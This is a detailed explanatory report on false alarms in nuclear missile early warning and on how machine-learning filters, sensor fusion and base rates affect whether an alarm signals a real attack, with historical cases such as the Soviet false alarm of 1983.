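# False alarms in AI-enabled early warning: how bias, bad data, malfunction and cyber interference produce false signs of attack

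## How missile warning works and where AI enters it

Early warning means detecting a missile or air attack and reporting it before it lands. The United States does this with satellites that pick up the heat of rocket engines, radars that track objects in flight, computers that turn the readings into reports, and command posts where officers decide what the reports mean. Russia also runs a large system that dates from the Cold War. Early warning gives leaders a few minutes to protect their forces or, if they choose launch on warning, to fire nuclear weapons before the attack arrives. It is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system that carries warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 alone consists of more than 200 ground,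 space and airborne systems.

Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. Most of the documented nuclear cases predate machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them. Armed forces now want machine learning to do part of the warning work. Whether that produces more or fewer false reports depends a good deal on which steps in the warning chain use it, so this section describes the chain first.

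### From launch to leader

In June 1980, warning displays twice showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to find out why. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the whole American warning chain and is one of the fullest public accounts of it. Much of the hardware has changed since then, but the sequence it describes is still recognisable.

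Suppose Russia fires an intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States. The flight takes about 30 minutes.

The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of the burning rocket motor, which satellites detect in the infrared. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, keeps the same part of the Earth in view all day. The original American warning satellites, the Defense Support Program, began flying in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. Their successor, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), is now likely to give the first indication of an attack. Software automatically compares the heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, but people still interpret the output, which is why *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026)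 describes the existing systems as semi-automated.

Some minutes later the missile comes within range of a ground radar. The sites at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain cover the shortest routes over the pole (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it can track an object whether or not its motor is still burning.

The data then go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado, whose computers analyse them and pass on the results. In 1980 there were three other major command posts: Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent data directly to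 all four posts. A duty officer could therefore compare NORAD's results with results that had not passed through NORAD. Data from the other radars reached the other posts only through NORAD.

When a reading looks threatening or ambiguous, the command posts confer, and Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference. A missile display conference brings together the duty officers and ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data show a threat to North America. If there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference adds more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can direct the first steps to help forces survive, such as getting aircraft ready to take off. A missile attack conference brings in all the senior leaders, including the president.

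Each level of conference was much rarer than the one below it. Between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, the system held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. It held four threat assessment conferences, none of them over a real attack. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Staff were therefore handling odd readings several times a day, and almost all of these went no further than the lowest level.

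Hays describes a similar sequence today, in which early sessions assess the warning data, missile attack conferences coordinate a response, and final sessions oversee the sending of orders. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. For a missile from a submarine, or a hypersonic weapon (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres in flight), it may be only minutes. Detection, radar confirmation and the conferences all use up part of that time, and the president has only the remainder in which to decide.

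### Indications, alarms and responses

People use "false alarm" for everything from a flicker on a screen to a near-launch, which causes a lot of confusion, so this report uses four separate terms. A spurious indication is any signal, track or report that suggests an attack when there is none. A false alarm is a spurious indication that passes the first checks and sets off a formal alert or assessment. A missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to report. A mistaken response is the use of force against a supposed attacker who has not attacked.

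Infrared warning satellites detect forest fires as well as missile launches. If a fire flares up near a missile base and the software flags it as a possible launch, that is a spurious indication. If the operator notices that the hot spot isn't moving and dismisses it, there is no false alarm. If the operator is unsure and senior officers convene a threat assessment conference, there is a false alarm. If the radars then find nothing and the conference closes without anyone firing, there is no mistaken response. Meanwhile, a real missile with an unusually faint plume could rise elsewhere without triggering anything, which would be a missed attack.

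The detection threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the system reports an attack. Lowering it lets more fires trigger false alarms, while raising it makes the system more likely to miss a faint missile. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" and attributed the many indications that came to nothing to the need for a sensitive system. Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error at once, but with any software, changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

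### Two kinds of sensor, one picture

The main protection against a single misleading sensor is dual phenomenology, the principle that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics should agree before anyone treats an attack as real. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar echo. Orbiting debris may confuse a radar, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

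Requiring both infrared sensors and radar to report an attack can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given night. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same night about one night in a million. But the requirement also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each would detect a real attack 95% of the time, both would detect it only about 90% of the time. Waiting for both also delays the warning by minutes, because the radar can't confirm anything until the missile comes into range.

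All of this assumes that the errors are independent. The calculation is wrong if one fault can produce both readings, such as a fault in a computer or communications link that handles both data streams after they leave the sensors.

Sensor fusion is software that merges data from several sensors into one picture. The new generation of missile-tracking satellites needs it because one satellite can fix the direction of a hot object but not its distance, so it produces only a two-dimensional track. Software on the ground combines tracks of the same object from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

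Dual phenomenology keeps two sources separate so that each can be checked against the other. Fusion combines them, so a commander who receives only the combined picture loses that check. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. It may well do so, because a program that weighs heat, speed and radar echo together has more evidence than one that has only heat. Hays adds the condition that the fusion software must preserve the corroborated indications of independent sensors. That would mean showing officers the separate infrared and radar readings next to the merged result, much as the posts of 1980 could compare the direct feed with NORAD's.

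### What a classifier and a language model do

A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories. Engineers give it thousands of past tracks, each labeled "missile" or "not a missile", for example, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. In use, it gives each new track a score, say 0.93 for "missile", and the system compares that score with the detection threshold. Hays points out that the Defense Support Program satellites already used automatic recognition in the 1970s to pick missile plumes out of the background. Deriving the rule from examples is new. It lets the classifier draw on dozens of features at once, but it can also make it hard to explain why a particular track scored 0.93. A classifier could run on the satellite, in the ground station that processes the satellite's data, at a radar that has to tell warheads from decoys,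 or as part of the fusion software.

A language model works mainly on text. It is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, and by doing this repeatedly it can summarise reports, answer questions about them or draft an assessment. It is not well suited to deciding whether a hot spot is a rocket. It is more likely to be used later in the chain, at the command posts, where staff combine the tracks with intelligence about what the other side is doing and then brief a conference. When it goes wrong, it can produce a clear, well-written paragraph that the sensor data don't support, whereas a classifier produces a bad score.

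### What is in service and what is planned

The newest parts of the American chain confirmed to be in service are more automated than their predecessors, but public descriptions of them don't show that they use AI. On 23 September 2025 Space Operations Command, which then ran the Space Force's warning units, accepted new software for processing warning-satellite data at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. It described the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated", and did not mention AI. In December 2025 Combat Forces Command accepted a new missile warning radar at Clear, designed to tell lethal objects from harmless ones in a crowded sky. The command attributes this ability to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", without specifying whether they use AI.

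The clearest case of machine learning in missile warning is a filter for false missile tracks, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the Space Force wanted the filter because its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 "false alarms" for every real event. Nearly all of these false alarms must be spurious indications in the stricter sense, since senior officers do not convene 6,500 times a month. The figures imply about five real events a month, where a real event is a missile launch somewhere in the world, such as a test or a launch in another country's war, and not an attack on the United States. The filter examines dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones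 as the data come in.

In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. The reduction is useful, but in daily operations it would still leave around 240 false tracks for each real one. Sodders does not say how many of the test tracks were real. If the mix matched daily operations, only about 83 were, and a perfect score on 83 launches is statistically compatible with a filter that loses up to 3 or 4% of them. A test set with many more real launches would support a much stronger claim. Missed launches matter because the filter sits between the existing processing software and the operator's screen, so the operator can reject a false track that the filter keeps but never sees a real one that it drops.

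Northrop's software should be classed as a prototype until there is an announcement that it has been accepted. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that Northrop was still refining it. Acceptance was planned by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gave 2025 as the scheduled start of operational use. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful".

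A much more ambitious project is so far only a request to industry. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The requirements quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) would put AI at nearly every stage between sensor and commander. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. The alerts should support three ways of working. With an analyst in the loop, a person checks the output before it triggers any action. With a human on the loop, the software proceeds while a person supervises and can step in. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to another machine,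 and the unit asked for links that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

Peck presents this as a tool for missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must decide in seconds which incoming objects to shoot at. An automated workflow is easier to justify there than in reporting a nuclear attack to a president, and nothing Peck quotes from the request concerns nuclear launch decisions. But missile defence and nuclear warning share radars and satellites, so a fast alert made for one could easily reach the other. The targets for speed and data volume are numerical, while the target for accuracy is only a "significant" improvement over existing systems. A confidence score helps a commander only if it is well calibrated, meaning that alerts scored at 90% turn out to be right about 90% of the time, and real attacks are far too rare to check this.

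The planned satellites in low Earth orbit will add a great deal of data for such software to process. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. It wants to track hypersonic weapons, which the high-orbit satellites may not follow well, and to avoid depending on a handful of large satellites that could be targeted. A processor on board each tracking satellite will detect possible missiles in the raw images and form a track with position, motion and brightness before anything is sent to the ground. GAO does not mention machine learning in its description of that processor, so calling these "AI satellites" would be a guess. They will, however, automate more of the judgement at the start of the warning chain, and under harder conditions. A low satellite has a given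 spot in view for only about 10 minutes, and its own speed makes it harder to separate a target from background clutter.

The agency launched its first demonstration satellites in April 2023. GAO found that the agency was overestimating the readiness of some critical technology and that the schedule had already slipped. Full capability requires a third operational batch, which the agency plans to start launching in 2029.

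| System | Place in the chain | Status | AI in the public description |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ground software at Buckley (Space Operations Command) | Processing of satellite data | In service since September 2025 | None; "more automated" |
| New radar at Clear (Combat Forces Command) | Ground radar | In service for missile warning since December 2025 | None; missile-defence algorithms |
| False-track filter (Sodders) | Between processing and operator | Prototype; use planned for 2025 | Machine learning |
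| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine (Peck) | Fusion, alerts and links to command systems | Request to industry, September 2026 | AI throughout |
| Low-orbit tracking satellites (GAO) | Detection in orbit, fusion on the ground | Early satellites launched; full capability needs launches from 2029 | None in the account of on-board processing |

The military has certified SBIRS for nuclear warning through a long process meant to show that a system introduces no error or ambiguity into the chain of command. An SBIRS report alone might be enough to wake the president. The large new satellite constellations lack that certification, and their data is of lower quality. Hays asks how officers should weigh that data against SBIRS reports, a problem that will arise whether or not the new satellites use AI. Hays also asks what assurance is possible once machine learning helps to merge the two,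 and nobody has published an answer to either question.

Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into American NC3 is already under way. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence about warning in particular, because testing a language model on research problems at a laboratory is very different from placing one in a command post. They also cite better evidence, that in 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which now commands the nuclear forces, called AI central to modernising NC3. Hays, writing six months later, found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Both can be true, since a filter in a ground station is not formally a critical decision point, even though it determines what the people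 at those points see.

Firm evidence, such as a named program, a test result or an acceptance date, is much harder to find for Russia and China than for the United States. Saltini and colleagues compare the three countries' command systems. Russia, like the United States, has a vast old network under a single decision-maker and must replace ageing parts without ever switching it off. China started from a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit, which in their view lets it deploy current technology quickly. If they are right, China could add machine learning to its warning chain more easily than Russia or the United States could. The comparison does not show, however, what software Russian and Chinese warning centres actually run.

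## Why most attack alarms are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still give almost nothing but false alarms, because real attacks are rare. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at the United States, so every US alarm of a nuclear attack has been false. The chance that the next one is real depends on how often the system detects a real attack, how often it raises an alarm without one, and how likely an attack was before the alarm went off.

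### Moving the threshold

Suppose a program scores each night's sensor data for how much it looks like an attack. The scores average 0 on quiet nights and 4 on nights with an attack. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a little. With an alarm threshold of 2, the program raises a false alarm on 2.3% of quiet nights, or about eight times a year, and misses 2.3% of attacks. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to about one every two years, but the program then misses 16% of attacks.

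*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes the two errors in this trade-off as failing to strike back when under attack and striking back when there is no attack. A better program can ease the trade-off, and people hope AI will provide one. If a program raised the average attack score from 4 to 5, keeping the threshold at 3 would cut missed attacks to 2.3% without adding false alarms.

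Waiting for more evidence has much the same effect as raising the threshold. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst deciding when to alert a leader. The analyst must balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, while leaving as much time to respond as the response plans assume. For example, if a bomber crew needs ten minutes to get away, a warning with five minutes left is too late, even if it is very reliable.

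The right threshold also depends on what the alarm sets off. When displays showed missiles on 3 June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines almost at once. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, because aircraft have very few minutes to escape an attack and getting them ready does not by itself send them on attack missions. The crews soon shut the engines down, but a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes making the president's decision reversible too, by letting the president order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning turned out to be false.

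### Bayes' rule

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is 99.9% accurate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates this with the search for radio signals from extraterrestrials. Suppose 10 of a million signals are artificial and the rest are natural, and a detector classifies either kind correctly 99.9% of the time. It will almost certainly flag all 10 artificial signals, but it will also flag 0.1% of the 999,990 natural ones, or about 1,000. Only about one flagged signal in a hundred is therefore artificial. People tend to assume that an alarm from such a detector is 99.9% likely to be real because they forget the base rate, which here is the share of all signals that are artificial.

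Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In words, the chance that an alarm is real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, real and false. In symbols, where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given":

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P(attack) is the prior, the chance of an attack before anyone considers the alarm. The rule is easier to work out in one's head when it is written with odds. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is if there is an attack than if there isn't. This ratio measures how strong the alarm is as evidence.

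### A worked example from 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater counted false alarms over the 547 days from January 1979 to June 1980. There were 147 display conferences over possible threats, or about 0.27 a day. There were four threat assessment conferences, which are held for serious alarms, or about 0.0073 a day (one every four and a half months).

The other numbers have to be assumptions. In this example, the system would detect 99% of real attacks. The chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on a calm day, or about one attack in 270 years, and 1 in 100 on each day of a severe crisis. The crisis figure is very high, as it implies about a 26% chance of nuclear attack over a month.

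On a calm day, the chance of a real alarm is 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099, and the chance of a false one is about 0.0073, so roughly one threat assessment conference in 740 concerns a real attack. On a crisis day, the chance of a real alarm is 0.0099 and the chance of a false one is about 0.0072, so the alarm is real about 58% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the prior probability of an attack, because the sensors, the software and the alarm are identical in both cases.

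| Alarm | False alarms per day | Chance it is real on a calm day | Chance it is real on a crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display conference over a possible threat | 0.27 | 1 in 27,000 | 4% |
| Threat assessment conference | 0.0073 | 1 in 740 | 58% |
| Threat assessment conference, with false alarms cut tenfold | 0.00073 | 1 in 75 | 93% |

As the first two rows show, officers in the lowest conferences dismissed nearly all the possible threats, which made the alarms they passed on about 37 times stronger as evidence of an attack.

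An alarm on a calm day can still be very convincing. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes the first of the four alarms, on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon's command centre phoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, to report that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Odom later said the call had made him wonder how to spend the remaining four or five minutes. On the assumptions above, the chance that the missile existed was less than 1 in 700.

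### Problems with the counts

Four is a small number, and it is not clear that it is the right one. The alarm on 14 March 1980, Washington time, was about real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands area for troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the national security adviser that launches from there were not unusual, but that the "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The alarm was false because there was no attack, but a program better at recognising missiles would not have prevented it.

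The conference of 3 June 1980 is also an odd one to count, because all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong by the time the duty officer convened it. The officer used it partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Three days later the same fault produced almost the same false data, and bomber crews again started their engines. That incident isn't among the four because this time officers kept it below the level of a threat assessment conference, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day.

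Depending on which of these incidents one counts, the total could reasonably be anything from two to five, which would put the calm-day figure between 1 in 370 and 1 in 920. Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of incidents. If the system had a steady underlying rate of false alarms, four in 547 days would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of anything from one to ten in such a period. Across that range, the calm-day figure goes from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,900, and the crisis figure falls from 83% to 35%.

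False alarms were also unusually frequent in 1979–80. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a longer record, from 1977 to 1983. Four of those seven years had no threat assessment conferences, and the other three had two each. Six in seven years is a third of the 1979–80 rate. At that lower rate, a calm-day alarm would be real about once in 240 times, and a crisis alarm about 81% of the time.

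The number of lower-level conferences is an even worse measure of error, because staff also held routine ones when they repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Marsh gives three other reasons why display conferences were increasing: new and more sensitive sensors needed calibration and testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for convening a conference. Conferences over possible threats varied from 43 to 255 a year in Barrett and colleagues' data, presumably for similar reasons.

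Nobody outside the military can repeat the exercise for today's system, because NORAD stopped releasing the rates in the mid-1980s. The exact figures above are therefore unreliable. The general result is much more reliable, because with any of these counts an alarm on a calm day is almost certainly false, while an alarm in a severe crisis might well be real.

### Fewer false alarms, more believable ones

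Cutting false alarms tenfold, the sort of gain that developers promise from machine learning, raises the chance that a serious alarm is real from 1 in 740 to 1 in 75 on a calm day, and from 58% to 93% in a crisis. Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously when the system rarely gives false ones, but the remaining false alarms will look just as credible as real ones.

A lower false-alarm rate doesn't automatically mean a lower risk of war. Suppose a leader would launch only if at least 90% sure of an attack. In a crisis, an alarm from the old system would make the leader 58% sure, so no false alarm would lead to war. An alarm from the improved system would make the leader 93% sure, so every false alarm would lead to war, and the chance of one in a month-long crisis would be about 2%. If a leader's chance of launching instead equaled the chance that the alarm is real, the improvement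 would cut the risk of a mistaken launch about sixfold. Real leaders surely fit neither description, and nobody has data on how a president's willingness to launch changes with the strength of the warning.

Barrett and colleagues found a related effect in their mathematical model of inadvertent nuclear war, which starts when one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack. When they reduced the rate of false alarms, the estimated risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. This is because of how the model estimates the chance that officials will promote a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. American officials have never done so, and each conference that ends without promotion is evidence that they seldom would. The formula puts the average chance of promotion for the next conference at 1 in 72 after 70 such conferences, but at 1 in 9 after only seven. On that formula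 alone, a tenfold cut in alarms reduces the expected number of promotions by only about a fifth.

This concerns what an analyst can infer from a short record, and it doesn't show that officers become more credulous when alarms are rare. But when alarms are rare, staff get little practice at dismissing them, and outsiders get little evidence that staff can do so.

### Independent sensors and shared faults

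Dual phenomenology greatly reduces false alarms, but only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If a satellite and a radar each falsely report an attack on 1% of days, independent errors will coincide on 0.01% of days, or about once every 27 years.

If a fault that affects both readings at once, such as one in a shared processor, occurs on 0.1% of days, the rate of false agreement rises to about 0.11%, or once in two and a half years. The shared fault is ten times rarer than either sensor's own errors, yet it causes about nine in ten of the false agreements. Making each sensor ten times more accurate would only lower the rate from 0.11% to 0.10%. A third sensor would hardly help either if its data went through the same processor.

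The main statistical worry about sensor fusion is that it can make a detection harder to trace back to separate kinds of sensor. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research that uses AI to merge several sensors' measurements into a single verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile.

Adding sensors can produce more false alarms even when the sensors' errors are independent. *SNEWS* describes a network that alerts astronomers to supernovae, or exploding stars, and is meant to send no more than one false alarm a century. If each detector gives one false signal a week, and the network sends an alert whenever any two detectors give signals within ten seconds of each other, it can meet that target with three detectors but not with four. Adding the fourth detector raises the number of pairs that might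 agree by accident from three to six. With four or more, the network has to require agreement among three detectors or use detectors that give fewer false signals. This calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, and the designers were still investigating whether false signals might be correlated. A constellation of several hundred missile-tracking satellites has tens of thousands of possible pairs, so agreement between two satellites would be a weak test unless the software also checked that they agreed on the object's position and motion.

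In a crisis, the two-sensor rule may not hold. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (the general assessment of whether an attack was likely). Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, the intelligence would already indicate an attack, so only one sensor would be needed. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case it was sabotage.

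Bayes' rule requires giving an alarm more credence in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. But lowering the threshold for raising an alarm makes each alarm weaker evidence. Suppose the two sensors each give a false alarm on 1% of days, detect 95% of attacks and share no faults, and the crisis prior is 1 in 100. If an alarm requires both sensors, it is real about 99% of the time. If either sensor is enough, false alarms occur on about 2% of days, and an alarm is real only about a third of the time. A commander could see both kinds of alarm labelled "high confidence".

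### Why testing takes so long

Suppose the military tests a new warning system only by running it and watching, and wants to confirm that it gives fewer than one false alarm in ten years. If the true rate were exactly one in ten years, the chance of seeing none would be 37% over 10 years, 14% over 20 and 5% over 30. The military would therefore need about 30 years without a false alarm to reach 95% confidence, or about 47 years with one.

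The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the absence of nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues looked at the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when neither the United States nor Russia launched a nuclear strike by mistake. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only an annual probability above about 8%. They concede that many readers will find 8% far too high to be a useful upper bound.

No AI program will stay unchanged for 30 years, and each time engineers retrain it or connect a new sensor, the old record becomes weaker evidence about the new version. Testers can go much faster by replaying recorded data or running simulations, but this only tests situations that somebody recorded or thought to simulate. Falcone and colleagues point out that missile launches are too infrequent to supply enough training data, so developers will have to simulate them from intelligence about other countries'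 missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the program will learn its errors, and there may be few real launches to expose them.

A system's accuracy on days without an attack does not show that it could recognize one. A program that output "no attack" every day, whatever the sensors picked up, would have a perfect record so far. Falcone and colleagues worry that a long run of correct "no attack" results will convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is.

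### What a confidence score can mean

Nobody can check a warning program's "90% probability of attack" the way weather forecasters check their calibration, by counting how often it rained on days they gave a 90% chance of rain. Every such attack alert in peacetime will have been false, and even that doesn't prove that the score is wrong, because a system that works well may give only false alarms for decades.

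American infrared satellites detect about five real launches a month, according to figures Sodders reported, so over several years engineers could check a score for "this track is a missile" against what happened. They couldn't check a score for "this missile is part of an attack on the United States" in the same way. If a display shows one number without a label for which score it is, officers may treat the attack score as if it had been tested like the missile score.

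Even for missiles, the meaning of a classifier's score depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and it gives a new track a score of 0.93. If the score was well calibrated on the training mix, a missile is about 13 times as likely as a false track to produce this evidence. But Sodders reported some 1,200 false tracks for every real one. At that rate, the chance that this track is a missile is only about 1%. Engineers can correct for the difference between the training mix and the real base rate when they know the real rate. They know it for missile launches, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks, and it can change within hours.

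Developers could avoid part of the problem by having the program report a likelihood ratio and leaving people to judge the prior probability of an attack. An officer might then read that the data are 100 times likelier under an attack than without one, and would have to combine this with a judgement about the crisis. Testers could measure how often such data appear on quiet days, but they would still need simulations to estimate how often a real attack would produce them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the concern that AI in nuclear command systems may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. A precise percentage chance of attack could easily create such confidence, even though it would not be based on data from real attacks.

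### Which error to fear more

Testing cannot settle what threshold a state should use for responding to an alarm, so the state has to choose partly by deciding which error it fears more. If a missed attack would be 99 times worse than a mistaken response, it makes sense to respond once the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. If the reverse is true, it makes sense to wait until the chance exceeds 99%. The crisis alarm in the worked example, with a 58% chance of a real attack, would justify a response in the first case but not in the second.

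Some evidence suggests that Chinese and American specialists differ in which errors concern them most. Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on military uses of AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the writers were mainly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives, or missed attacks, unlike US military analysts. Saalman called the review preliminary. The writings came from a wide range of universities and institutes, including ones for armoured forces and naval aviation, so they are better evidence of what concerns Chinese military engineers in general than of how anyone has tuned a warning system.

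The preference would make sense for a country that doubts its weapons could survive a first strike. In a 2018 interview with Gady, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman connected it to uncertainty about survivability and to a long-standing Chinese fear of being caught off guard by a new technology or a precision strike. A country confident that much of its force would survive can wait. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. Yet the United States adopted a launch-under-attack option in 1979 because officials feared that a surprise Soviet strike would leave it unable to retaliate.

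Some Chinese writers have examined false alarms. Richter and Tom cite an expert who, writing in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. They also cite researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy who have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Even if it did, a state would still have to decide how many missed attacks to risk for each false alarm it avoids.

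## Algorithmic bias towards seeing an attack

A false-alarm rate is an average over all the conditions in which a program runs, so it can hide conditions in which the program makes far more mistakes. Suppose two programs each mistake 1% of harmless tracks for missiles over a year. One makes its mistakes at random times, while the other makes them all in the four weeks when the sun sits low behind the missile fields, getting about 13% of harmless tracks wrong in that period. An official comparing the yearly rates would see no difference.

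Algorithmic bias here means a program's tendency to err in the same direction because of its training data, its design or the penalties its makers assigned to different errors. The program that fails in low sun has this kind of bias. Random errors tend to disappear when the system takes another reading, but a biased program repeats its mistake for as long as the conditions last, so the extra reports look like confirmation.

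People more often use "bias" to mean unfairness between social groups. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes a program that Amazon trained to filter job applications. Most of the successful past candidates in its training data were men, so the program learned to prefer men, and Amazon shut it down. A warning program can also become biased by the examples people happened to give it, but the harm is a wrong report about an attack. The bias may make the program too quick to see an attack or too slow to see one.

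### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

The most famous nuclear false alarm came from a program biased towards seeing an attack. The program followed fixed rules written by engineers and processed data from the Soviet Union's first warning satellites, Oko ("eye").

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how the Soviet warning satellites worked. Each circled the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow orbit, at altitudes from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. Near the top of its orbit, it could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock cover needed at least four satellites. The Soviet satellites looked sideways at the Earth's edge, so that a rising missile would show up against black space, whereas American warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth.

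This sideways view was partly a precaution against false alarms. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile stood out against space once it had climbed five or ten miles, while sunlight reflected from clouds or snow weakened as it passed through a great deal of air to reach the satellite. Other reasons were that a satellite fixed over the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory, and that the early satellites wore out too quickly to justify the cost of high fixed orbits.

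*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably went wrong. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little of it goes any one way, and the satellite's viewing angle weakened these ordinary reflections. But in this alignment, near the autumn equinox, the same angle could have let high clouds act as mirrors and send far more light straight at the satellite. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light.

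The reconstruction describes the clouds over Malmstrom as a "guess", but the official inquiry points to a similar cause. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time since then that the necessary conditions coincided.

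The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his screen showed "launch" and that the program rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for another missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Forden and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts came from different clouds catching the light one after another.

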